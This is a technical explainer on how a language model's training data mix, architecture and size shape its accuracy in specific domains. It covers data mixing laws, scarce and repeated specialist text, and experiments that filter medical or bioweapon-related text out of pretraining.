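# Training data, architecture and size: what decides a language model's accuracy in a given domain

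## What do data composition, architecture, size and domain accuracy mean?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. People use chatbots and coding assistants built on these models to answer questions in law, medicine, mathematics, programming and most other fields. Some models answer more of these questions correctly than others, and their ranking changes from field to field, so a model that leads in mathematics may trail in medicine. Three possible explanations are the text used in training, the network's design and its size.

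### Tokens, loss and bits per byte

A language model handles text as tokens, which are chunks of characters, often a word or part of a word, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. A tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. The network consists of parameters, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes the training procedure. The parameters start at random values. The network assigns a probability to each token in a stretch of text, given the tokens before it, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the actual next tokens get a higher probability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the whole process as training a predictor, or equivalently a compressor, on a very large corpus.

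The measure of success is the loss, which is the average of −log₂ p over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. A token given a probability of one half contributes one bit, and a token given one eighth contributes three. Lower is better. Papers often use natural logarithms, which only changes the unit. A loss is always measured on a particular text. Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models come from held-out text in the company's own codebase, so a low loss there is good evidence that a model predicts code well but much weaker evidence that it predicts case law well.

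Losses per token are not comparable between models with different tokenizers, because the same page makes more tokens under one than under another. The usual remedy is bits per byte:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss per token, in bits)

A byte is a unit of computer storage, and an ordinary English letter takes one. Suppose one model has an average loss of 3 bits per token with tokens four bytes long, and another has 3.5 bits per token with tokens five bytes long. The first model's loss is 0.75 bits per byte and the second's is 0.70, so the second predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token.

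Bits per byte is an imperfect remedy. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) found that even for untrained models, which give every token the same probability, bits per byte depends on the size of the vocabulary. Across 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers, bits per byte on a benchmark's own text correlated only weakly with the score on that benchmark. The strongest correlation was −0.30, on school mathematics problems. One reason is that a multiple-choice score depends only on which option gets the highest probability, while bits per byte also depends on how unexpected the whole form of the answer is. These findings don't count against using bits per byte when every model in a comparison has the same tokenizer, as is normal in experiments on training data.

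Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. Users care about accuracy, but it is a poor way to compare small models, which often do no better than guessing. Much of what researchers know about training data therefore comes from scoring small models by the bits per byte of the correct answer instead. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does this for its small models and uses accuracy for its large ones.

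### The stages of training, and what they cost

Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers released the data and the intermediate models along with the final ones. The first stage of training is pretraining, which for the version with 7 billion parameters uses 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Mid-training follows, on 100 billion tokens of selected text rich in mathematics, code and question-answer pairs. The next stage uses another 50 billion tokens that include long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been specifically trained as an assistant.

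Post-training turns the base model into a product. It includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for outputs that pass a check or that a judge rates highly. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, so pretraining accounts for roughly 97% of the text.

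Token counts are a poor guide to the data's influence, though. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scores 43.8% and the post-trained Olmo 3.1 Think scores 96.2%. The two figures come from different test suites, but the gap is too large to attribute to that difference. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning, so it captures none of this gap.

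The borders between the stages are also loose. *OctoThinker* (2025) notes that mid-training has no widely agreed definition, and defines it as a stage that falls between the other two and needs an intermediate amount of data and computation. Many developers put their most targeted data in mid-training. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-answer data out of the first stage partly because such data has an outsized effect on test results and would have made it harder to compare other sources.

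Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the usual estimate. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations for N parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, and over D tokens:

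training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

For the larger Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens, the estimate is 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²), or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it is about 2.5 × 10²³, less than a quarter as many, although that model processed slightly more text. The estimate leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the input.

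### The three factors

Data composition, or the mix, means the share of the training text that comes from each source or topic. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, write it as a list of non-negative weights, called mixing ratios (r), that add up to one. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, r is 0.761 for general web pages, 0.136 for academic PDFs, 0.069 for code from GitHub and 0.0004 for Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks. The developers chose these ratios. Code, for example, made up only about 1.5% of the pool they had collected, and they repeated it to raise its share. Because the weights add up to one, raising one domain's share lowers the share of at least one other, so an experiment that "adds code" at a fixed number of tokens also removes something else.

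Architecture is how a network is designed to compute, apart from its size. Most current models are transformers, in which each token draws directly on earlier tokens through an operation called attention. A recurrent network instead carries a running summary forward, and a hybrid combines the two. Architecture also includes smaller design choices, such as Olmo 3's use of a 4,096-token attention window in three out of every four layers.

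Size is N, the number of parameters. A dense model uses every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its blocks, so its size is given as two figures, total parameters and active parameters. The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) is labelled 16B-A3B, for about 16 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active on any one token. The compute formula uses the active count. Studies also differ on whether N includes the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes one difference between two well-known sets of results to this choice.

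A model's size is different from the amount of compute used to train it. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a larger one trained on less.

### Three meanings of "domain"

The word "domain" causes more confusion than the terms above because it has several meanings. In work on training data, it usually means a source, such as GitHub or Wikipedia, because the files come grouped by source. It can also mean a topic, such as medicine. In reports of test results, it means the subject label on a set of questions.

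Sources and topics only partly overlap. Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, sorted SlimPajama, a public corpus of 627 billion tokens from seven sources, into 12 topics. GitHub and the question site Stack Exchange were strongly tied to technology, while the two big web collections contained most topics, including law and health. None of the seven sources is specifically legal or medical, so the list of sources doesn't show what share of the corpus is legal text. Nor does the label "web pages", which covers 76% of Olmo 3's mix, show what share of those pages is legal text.

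Measuring the mix of topics in a corpus requires labelling its documents. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built classifiers that assign each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. Olmo 3's developers used the topic scheme to divide up their own web text. But the categories are a matter of choice (this scheme puts mathematics under science and technology), and the labels are noisy. When Peng and colleagues checked their own topic labels against a large language model's judgement, the first choices agreed 57% of the time. A figure such as "5% health" therefore depends on the labelling system as well as the corpus.

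Benchmark labels divide domains in yet another way. Olmo 3's test suite counts some medical questions as scientific and others as non-scientific. It places two sets of medical exam questions under science and technology, but it also includes MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam whose health subjects belong to a category called "Other", which the suite counts as non-scientific.

A benchmark's name also doesn't show which training topics will help with it. Wettig and colleagues used small models to predict the best mix of web data for two tests. For MMLU, the predicted mix unsurprisingly favoured science and technology, then history and health. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, it favoured home and hobbies, and fashion and beauty.

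### General level and domain strength

Suppose that two models take a law test and a medical test, with these invented scores:

| | Law | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82 | 76 | 79 |
| Model B | 62 | 72 | 67 |
| A minus B | 20 | 4 | 12 |

Model A is better at both. Its average lead of 12 points is a main effect, a difference in general level, and more compute or better training all round could produce it. But the lead is much larger in law than in medicine, and the difference of the differences measures by how much:

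(82 − 62) − (76 − 72) = 20 − 4 = 16 points

That 16-point gap is the domain strength, and a theory about legal training data would have to explain it. The main effect can be explained without such a theory. The subtraction also removes differences in test difficulty, because easier questions help both models. Model B's scores of 72 in medicine and 62 in law, for example, might differ only because the medical questions were easier.

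Comparing only two models doesn't show which one is unusual. A may be unusually good at law, or B may be unusually bad at law or unusually good at medicine. Telling these apart requires comparing more models and estimating each one's general level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives one way to estimate it, a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on a single scale even when the models were tested on different benchmarks. A model is then strong in a domain if it scores higher there than its place on the scale predicts.

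Percentage points are also an awkward unit because they treat a gain from 90% to 95% as equal to one from 50% to 55%, although the first halves a model's errors and the second removes a tenth of them. When scores are near the maximum on one test but not the other, how large a domain strength appears can depend on the choice of scale.

### Two kinds of evidence

The cleanest way to find out what a factor does is to change it alone and train again. For example, a researcher can raise the share of code while holding the architecture, size and number of tokens fixed, then compare the resulting models. This is expensive with large models. Developing Olmo 3 Think 32B occupied 1,024 processors for about 56 days, which would cost about $2.75 million at rental prices, and that paid for essentially one recipe. Researchers therefore use small models. For each way of dividing the corpus, Wettig and colleagues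 trained 512 models, each with 50 million parameters and on a billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, one such series used about one seven-thousandth of the compute that went into pretraining the larger Olmo 3. This approach assumes that what holds for tiny models also holds for big ones.

The alternative is to compare existing models. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) calls one-factor experiments rigorous but costly, and instead uses regressions on 92 released base models. Such comparisons are common because the models and their scores are already available, and because outsiders can rarely retrain a company's model. They are hard to interpret because the models differ in many ways at once. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B beats Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B by 7.2 points on a 2025 mathematics competition but loses to it by 9.8 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. That is a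 17-point swing between two models of the same nominal size. Olmo was trained on about a sixth as many tokens, the post-training differed, and Qwen's pretraining data is not public. The swing could come from differences in token count, post-training or data, or from sampling error or test questions that leaked into the training text.

Models from different makers can also share training data. Instella-MoE's mid-training, for example, used Olmo 3's published mix. Models with equally good pretraining can still end up differing in capability. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among open reasoning models with the same base-model loss, general capability scores rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open models.

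## How does a domain's share of the training mix affect accuracy in that domain?

Raising a domain's share of the training text usually lowers a model's loss in that domain, though each additional percentage point lowers it by less than the last. The effect is regular enough that researchers describe it with formulas, called "data mixing laws", and use them to predict how well a model would perform if trained on an untested mix. Most of these laws predict loss, and predicting accuracy from loss is less reliable. The laws also work best for domains with plenty of text, which specialist domains often lack.

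### Fitting a data mixing law

A researcher first trains many small models that differ only in their mixes, and measures each one's loss on held-out text from every domain. The researcher then fits a curve for each domain that predicts loss from the shares, searches the curves for the mix with the lowest predicted loss without training more models, and uses that mix for the big model.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, started with just two domains, code from GitHub and web pages. They trained models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixes, from 25% code to 75%. After they subtracted a constant from the losses and took logarithms, the results lay on a straight line against the domain's share, which means that the loss itself follows an exponential curve. For any number of domains, their formula is:

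L_i = c_i + k_i × exp(Σ_j t_ij × r_j)

Here L_i is the loss on domain i, r_j is the share of domain j, and Σ_j sums over all domains in the mix. The constant c_i is the part of the loss that no change of mix can remove, and k_i scales the part that the mix does affect. The coefficient t_ij measures how strongly text from domain j affects the loss on domain i, and a negative value means that the text lowers the loss.

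In an invented example, legal text has c = 1.5, k = 1 and t = −3, and its loss depends only on its own share of the mix. At a 5% share the loss is 1.5 + exp(−0.15), or 2.36. At 20% it is 2.05, and at 40% it is 1.80. Raising the share from 5% to 20% therefore lowers the loss by 0.31, while raising it another 20 points lowers it by only 0.25. The added share also has to come from some other domain, whose loss then goes up. If every domain counts equally, the best mix is the one where moving a point of share between any two domains would raise one domain's loss as much as it lowered the other's.

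The formula predicts well. With three domains, Ye and colleagues fitted it on 24 mixes and tested it on eight others. Its average error on code was 0.04, against 0.88 for always guessing the middle of the observed range. But the exponential is one of many curves that can do this, because shares lie between 0 and 1 and predicting a new mix mostly means interpolating between old ones. Another of the four formulas they tried was about as accurate, but they rejected it because it had more coefficients. They ruled out the power law, the usual choice in this field, because it goes to infinity as the share goes to zero, whereas a model that has never seen a contract can still predict one tolerably, since it has learned English elsewhere. A smooth curve like the exponential also can't show a threshold below which a small share teaches the model nothing.

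### What one domain's text does for another

Cross-terms are the coefficients that link two different domains. Suppose news reports have t = −1 for legal loss in the invented example. A mix with 20% legal text and 30% news then has a legal loss of 1.5 + exp(−0.6 − 0.3), or 1.91. A mix with 30% legal text and no news has the same loss, so adding 30 percentage points of news lowers it as much as adding 10 points of legal text.

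When Ye and colleagues fitted the formula to five broad groups of text from the Pile, a public corpus, most of the cross-terms were close to zero, so a domain's loss depended mainly on its own text. But training on dialogue lowered loss on internet text, and training on symbolic text (code and mathematics problems) raised it on prose.

The signs of the coefficients t_ij need careful interpretation because the shares add up to one. Adding 1 to every t_ij for a given domain and dividing k_i by e (about 2.72) leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the measured losses determine only the differences between the coefficients. "Symbolic text hurts prose" therefore means that symbolic text helps prose less than the text it replaces.

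*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) explains the interaction between domains as competition for a model's limited capacity. It treats each domain as a long list of skills whose frequencies fall off as a power law. The common skills, such as grammar and basic arithmetic, are the same in every domain, while the rare ones are different in each. A model can learn only a limited number of skills, and training favors those that most reduce the loss on the training mix. If the share of legal text goes up, every rare legal skill reduces that loss more, so the model learns more of the rare legal skills and fewer of the rare medical ones.

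The loss on domain i is then approximately:

L_i ≈ c_i × x_i^(−b_i) + A_i × (D × r_i)^(−a_i) + E_i

Here x_i is how far down domain i's list of skills the model gets, which depends on the model's size and on every domain's share. D is the number of training tokens, so D × r_i is the number from domain i. The second term is the error from skills that the model has capacity for but too little training data to learn fully. E_i is the irreducible loss.

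The second term, practice, shifts the best training mix towards domains that are harder to learn. With the capacity term alone, the best mix would always match the test mix, which experiments don't support.

Dai and Zheng prove their result for a form of linear regression, a much simpler system than a transformer, and assume that domains share no rare skills. This assumption rules out learning about one specialist domain from another's data, though a model might learn some medicine from case law on negligence. They argue that overlap changes little, and on simulated data their formula still fitted well when domains shared up to 40% of their rare skills. Real domains, such as mathematics and physics, could overlap more than that.

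### Adding size and the amount of text

Ye and colleagues' formula holds for one model size and one length of training. To apply it to larger models, they also extrapolated over training length and model size. They trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 30 billion tokens each, then used the results to predict the best mix for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Trained on the predicted mix, the larger model needed only 73% of the training steps to match one trained on the corpus's default mix. They estimate that the default mix would have needed 48% more steps to reach the same final loss as the predicted mix.

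Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, put everything into one formula:

L = E + 1 / (Σ_j C_j × r_j^γ_j) + A / N^α + B / D^β

The last two terms are standard and reduce the loss as the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D increase. Because the mix has a separate term, the best mix is the same at every size. In a second version of the law, A and B also depend on the mix, so the best mix can change as models grow.

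They fitted both versions to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to predict the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The simpler version's errors ranged from 0.3% on a collection of web pages to 4.5% on Wikipedia. The second version halved the error on Wikipedia but doubled it on code, so it isn't clear from these runs whether the best mix changes. With four to eight domains, 10 to 20 different mixes were enough for a good fit.

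By the 6ND estimate, the method's fitting runs took about 2.5 × 10²² operations, roughly four times as many as training the 7-billion-parameter model they were meant to inform. The method is worthwhile when the final run is far larger. For example, the same fitting runs would equal about a fortieth of the compute used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3.

Dai and Zheng compared the laws on 64 existing models with 1 billion parameters each, trained on different mixes of 17 domains. On mixes left out of the fit, the average error was 1.5% for their formula, 2.2% for Shukor and colleagues' and 7.0% for the exponential law. The 7.0% makes the exponential law look worse than it is, since its average absolute error was 0.059, compared with 0.034 for Dai and Zheng's formula. The exponential law also has 323 coefficients, compared with 85 in Dai and Zheng's formula, and fewer than 64 mixes is little data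 for fitting that many.

A better test is whether a law can predict a good mix for a model much larger than those it was fitted on. Dai and Zheng used runs of 122-million-parameter models to choose a mix for a 1-billion-parameter model. Their mix did as well as one from Shukor and colleagues' law, which used runs of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) applies this approach to mixture-of-experts models with up to 55 billion total and 1.2 billion active parameters, and reports higher benchmark accuracy than mixes from other methods gave.

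### From loss to test scores

Shukor and colleagues also showed how the mix can affect accuracy by training four models that differed only in the shares of their seven data sources. All four had 7 billion parameters and the same architecture, and were trained on 150 billion tokens. The researchers used their law to choose two of the mixes, one to minimise the average loss over the seven sources and the other to minimise the loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset for training assistants.

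| Mix | MMLU (exam questions) | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | ARC-Easy (school science) | PIQA (physical common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus's own proportions | 25 | 51 | 70 | 79 |
| Equal shares | 30 | 46 | 70 | 78 |
| Lowest predicted average loss | 32 | 60 | 71 | 79 |
| Lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes | 37 | 67 | 70 | 79 |

Changing only the mix raised MMLU accuracy by 12 points between the model trained on the corpus's own proportions and the one trained on the best mix. The first model scored about the same as random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. The mix made almost no difference on school science and physical common sense. Each mix had only one model, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Some of the MMLU gain may come from learning how to handle multiple-choice questions rather than from knowing more law or medicine.

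If the aim is accuracy, researchers can predict benchmark results directly from the shares, without modeling the loss. This year's largest open example is from Marin, a project that trains language models in public. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the Marin team chose a mix. The team began with 152 open datasets containing 25.25 trillion tokens. They removed 2.13 trillion tokens of duplicates and another 13.66 billion tokens in documents that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark. They sorted the rest into 40 topics and split each topic into five quality bands, making 200 buckets. Then they trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixes of the buckets and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the 200 shares.

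The approach follows *RegMix*, which used 512 models of 1 million parameters to pick a mix for a model a thousand times larger. Marin divides the data much more finely, with five shares for medicine instead of one, so the regression can favour good medical text without favouring all of it. But with 200 buckets and 1,000 runs, there are only about five runs per bucket. A full table of cross-terms would have 40,000 entries, far too many to estimate from those runs, so the regression has to assume that most of the effects are simple.

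The result also depends on which benchmarks go into the regression. Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) show how much that choice can matter in *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*. They trained the same small models, with 58 to 705 million parameters, on two very different corpora: the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and BabyLM, a collection that includes child-directed speech, dialogue and simple Wikipedia articles. The corpora had equal word counts, 10 million in one set of runs and 37 million in another.

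Models trained on BabyLM did better on grammar than models trained on Britannica in all 20 matched comparisons. The Britannica models did better in 18 of 20 on entity tracking, a test in which the model reads a series of operations on objects, such as moving things between boxes, and picks the right description of where everything ends up. For the main 58-million-parameter model trained on 10 million words, BabyLM led by about 8 points in grammar and Britannica led by about 20 in entity tracking. At 37 million words, Britannica's lead in entity tracking shrank to about 5 points. The two corpora were nearly tied on a test of basic world knowledge.

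The 20 comparisons are not fully independent, because they come from ten model set-ups with two random seeds each, and some of the models learned partly from the predictions of others. BabyLM also produced 1.37 times as many tokens from the same number of words, but the main contrast remained when Vaira and colleagues evened out the amount of training. They can't say which property of Britannica matters. The average Britannica article has over 1,000 words and the average BabyLM document has nine, so a plausible explanation is practice in following one subject for a long time, which a list of topic shares would not capture.

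### When the specialist text runs out

In the invented law example, more legal text always helps because the formulas are built that way, but this result depends on a supply of fresh text. In their three-domain experiment, Ye and colleagues left out mixes that would have used up any source, and Shukor and colleagues list their assumption of unlimited data as a limitation. Specialist text is often scarce, and giving a scarce source a large share of the mix means repeating the same documents many times.

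Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) show in *Repetition Mismatch* that repeating data can ruin the usual method of tuning a mix on small runs. They combined web pages with WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles with only 117 million tokens, and looked for the mix with the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a full run of 3.74 billion tokens, the best share of WikiText was 15%, or nearly five passes through it. Raising the share beyond about 20% increased the loss on held-out WikiText.

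In a run one-sixteenth as long, the best mix was instead WikiText alone, because the run's 232 million tokens amount to only two passes through it. Using that mix for the full run would leave out web pages and go through WikiText 32 times.

The remedy is to shrink the scarce source in proportion to the run. When a run is one-sixteenth as long and uses one-sixteenth of WikiText, a given share means the same number of passes over the text as in the full run. This cut the short runs' error in estimating the best share from 85 percentage points to at most 10. For abstracts of medical papers from PubMed, it cut the error from 70 points to 15.

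The correction failed for the smallest model, with 30 million parameters. Its best mix involved about 24 passes through WikiText, and after the shrinking there was too little distinct text left to learn from. Finding the best share at two run lengths and extending the trend can also give a good answer. At 1.17 billion parameters, this method came within 9 points on WikiText, but it used 19% of the full run's tokens for each mix tried, compared with 6% for a single corrected run. Zhou and colleagues therefore mainly offer a way to use fewer tokens, and a warning against copying a mix from one short run. Their longest runs are tiny by current standards, and they measured loss rather than test scores.

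### Early or late

Scarcity also affects when a model should see specialist text. The usual advice is to save it for fine-tuning, when a finished base model is trained further on the specialist text alone, but this tends to make the model worse at everything else. Ye and colleagues instead trained a 70-million-parameter model further on blends of its original corpus and Python code. Their law, fitted to four blends, correctly predicted the share of Python at which the model improved at code without getting worse on the original corpus.

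An alternative to fine-tuning alone is to include the specialist text in pretraining from the start, at a share of a few per cent, and then fine-tune on it as well. Experiments in 2026 compared the two approaches using models of 1 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens of pretraining and specialist collections of 300 million tokens. Including the specialist text from the start made the final loss on that text lower by 2.0% for symbolic music, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Chemistry probably gained least because ordinary web text already resembles it most. The models pretrained on the mix also lost less general knowledge during fine-tuning.

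The reason seems to be overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse on new text of the same kind. In fine-tuning, overfitting began after about five passes through the collection. A model pretrained with the collection as 5% of its mix went through it 33 times, mixed with general text, yet still overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model that had not been trained on the collection before. The number of passes possible before overfitting evidently depends on how diluted the text is and how long the run lasts, and longer runs require smaller shares.

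Mid-training blends its targeted data with other text, unlike the fine-tuning in these experiments, so these results may not count against it. However, blending general text back in at the late stage did not remove the advantage of starting early, which suggests that timing itself matters, at least for fields that are rare on the web.

### Do these methods beat equal shares?

The simplest mix gives every source the same share and needs no small runs. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of choosing a mix against equal shares, using models of 160 million parameters on six combinations of sources. None of the five beat equal shares on all six combinations. Skill-It, which adjusts the shares while the model trains, beat them on five. Ye and colleagues' law and a plain search over ten mixes each beat them on four. DoReMi and DoGE, which also adjust shares during a training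 run, beat them on three and one, respectively.

The problem was in the coefficients, not the form of the laws. When Chen, Hu and colleagues fitted the exponential formula to a large set of runs, it explained 99% of the variation in loss. The methods that adjust shares during training rely on shortcuts to estimate how much one domain's text helps another, and the estimates were often far from the measured effects. Ye and colleagues' law was probably fitted to too few runs. It did worst on the full set of seven sources, where it has nine coefficients per domain and the test allowed ten runs to fit them. Shukor and colleagues needed about 20 mixes for six or eight domains. Chen, Hu and colleagues suggest that a larger budget would have helped.

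The paper also introduces Aioli, a method that re-estimates the coefficients during training. It did slightly better than equal shares on all six combinations. On all seven sources together, it lowered perplexity, a measure derived from the loss, from 26.4 to 26.2.

Later work is more favourable. *CHAMELEON* (Xie, Tonin and Cevher, 2025) gives larger shares to sources that resemble the others, based on a small model's internal representations of them. On models with 684 million parameters, this beat giving every source an equal share. Finding the mix took 0.8 hours of processor time, compared with 56 hours to train the model. In the same test, CHAMELEON did about as well as DoGE, the method that came last for Chen, Hu and colleagues. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the set-up, and nearly all of the favourable results come from researchers testing their own methods. The survey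 of mixing methods by Chen and colleagues lists the lack of standard evaluations among the field's main problems, along with mixes that don't carry over to other data or models.

A domain's share of the mix still matters. A bad mix can raise perplexity substantially, as DoReMi's worst choice did, from 41.6 to 48.5. But performance changes little near the best mix, so a method can miss it by several percentage points and perform almost as well. Zhou and colleagues, for example, could not reliably distinguish the results of using 15% WikiText from those of using 20%.

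Equal shares are also harder to beat in these tests than they would be elsewhere, because Chen, Hu and colleagues scored every model on its average over the sources, each counted equally. In Dai and Zheng's theory, competition for capacity makes the best training mix match the test mix, which here is equal shares, and only the practice term moves the best mix away from that. A developer who wants a model that is strong in one field has a different target from this equal average. In Shukor and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, the mix chosen for the average over all sources beat equal shares by 2 points on MMLU, and the mix chosen for a specific target beat equal shares by 7.

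## What happens when a domain's text is removed from training?

When researchers remove a domain's text from the training data, a model loses much of its skill in that domain and little elsewhere. Removal tests the text's contribution more directly than the mixing experiments, most of which compare one sizeable share of the training data with another. The size of the loss depends on how thorough the removal is, because a domain's facts also appear in documents about other subjects.

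### Removing medicine

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed the medical text from educational web pages and trained models on the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge they want to keep out of models. Medical text included symptoms, treatments, drugs, diseases and human physiology, but not psychology, public health or non-medical genetics. They wanted the models to be bad at medicine but still good at everything else, including the neighbouring field of biology.

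The study compared document filtering, which drops every page that a classifier judges to be medical, with token filtering, which drops only the medical words and phrases, wherever they occur. Medical text is scattered across the web, and only about 23% of the pages had no medical tokens at all. The document classifier marked 18% of pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens on those pages were medical. Document filtering therefore misses many medical passages and discards a lot of non-medical text.

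Token filtering needs a label for every token. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. In one built for Google's Gemma 2 9B model, they found 600 medical features. They counted a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it very strongly. They also counted its neighbours if any of the features responded to them at all, so the rule could label all of "insert the catheter" as medical, not just "catheter". Running this procedure on an entire corpus would take too much compute, so they labelled a sample and used it to train a much smaller classifier, which disagreed with the original labels about 11% of the time.

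Token filtering has two versions. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is never trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token, so the model doesn't read it either.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At 521 million parameters, they tried filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When token filtering and document filtering worsened prediction of medical text by the same amount, token filtering worsened prediction of biology text less.

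They then gave the 1.8-billion-parameter models some instruction tuning and tested them on exam questions. The filtered models scored close to random guessing on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The models also answered common health questions in their own words, and a judge model rated the token-filtered models' answers at most a tenth as correct as the unfiltered model's. One filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". The filtered models followed general instructions about as well as the unfiltered one.

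### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford summarise the damage as a compute slowdown:

compute slowdown = C_filtered ÷ C_unfiltered

The slowdown is the compute used to train the filtered model (C_filtered) divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text (C_unfiltered). For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000 with token removal and about 30 with document filtering.

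The models were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so by the 6ND estimate the largest took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. Dividing that by 7,000, the factor for token filtering, gives about 5.7 × 10¹⁶, enough to train an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters. The token-filtered model therefore predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model one eightieth of its size. For document filtering, where the factor is 30, the equivalent unfiltered model has about 330 million parameters. The factor of 7,000 is less certain than the factor of 30 because the smallest unfiltered model in the series had 61 million parameters, and the estimate apparently extends the trend below that.

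A developer without medical text could try to match the unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter model on medicine by using more compute. If the slowdown stayed at a factor of 7,000, this would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the pretraining compute of the larger Olmo 3. After document filtering, it would take about 1.2 × 10²² operations, or a twentieth of the smaller Olmo 3's pretraining compute.

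Both figures are probably too low, because the slowdown grew with model size. With almost no medical text left in their training data, the filtered models improve at medicine more slowly as compute increases. If medical loss falls in proportion to C^(−a) for the unfiltered models and C^(−b) for the filtered ones, where C is compute and b is smaller than a, then a filtered model needs 10^(a/b) times as much compute to match the improvement an unfiltered model gets from a tenfold increase. If b were half of a, that would be a hundredfold increase.

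The 7,000 figure also overstates how much medical knowledge is missing. A token-filtered model is never trained to produce medical words, so its loss on medical text is high almost by design. Rathi and Radford acknowledge this and ran the exam tests partly because of it.

The slowdown is also much smaller when even a little medical text gets past the filter. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Filtering was about ten times less effective when it began 40% of the way through training instead of at the start. Models evidently learn a lot from a little medical text. This helps explain why document filtering, which missed many passages, had so much less effect.

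### Removing hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested document filtering on larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. They removed text related to biological weapons and tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to such weapons but harmless in itself. Apart from chance variation between runs, the models differed only in their training data.

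The strong filter dropped every document with two or more terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of mid-training documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in mid-training it used a classifier to rescue harmless documents, so it dropped only 5.0% of them. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page on which the research group published the baseline model, gives the scores:

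| Test (% correct) | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, options shown together | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
| WMDP-Bio, each option scored separately | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4 | 76.9 | 75.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8 | 55.8 | 55.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 54.1 | 47.3 |

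Random guessing gets 25% on WMDP-Bio. When the models scored each option separately, the strong filter removed all of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. When they saw the options together, the weak filter removed half of the lead. Some of the remaining lead may come from test-taking tricks rather than knowledge of biology. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer gets 46%. O'Brien and colleagues had dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but this may not have removed every such clue.

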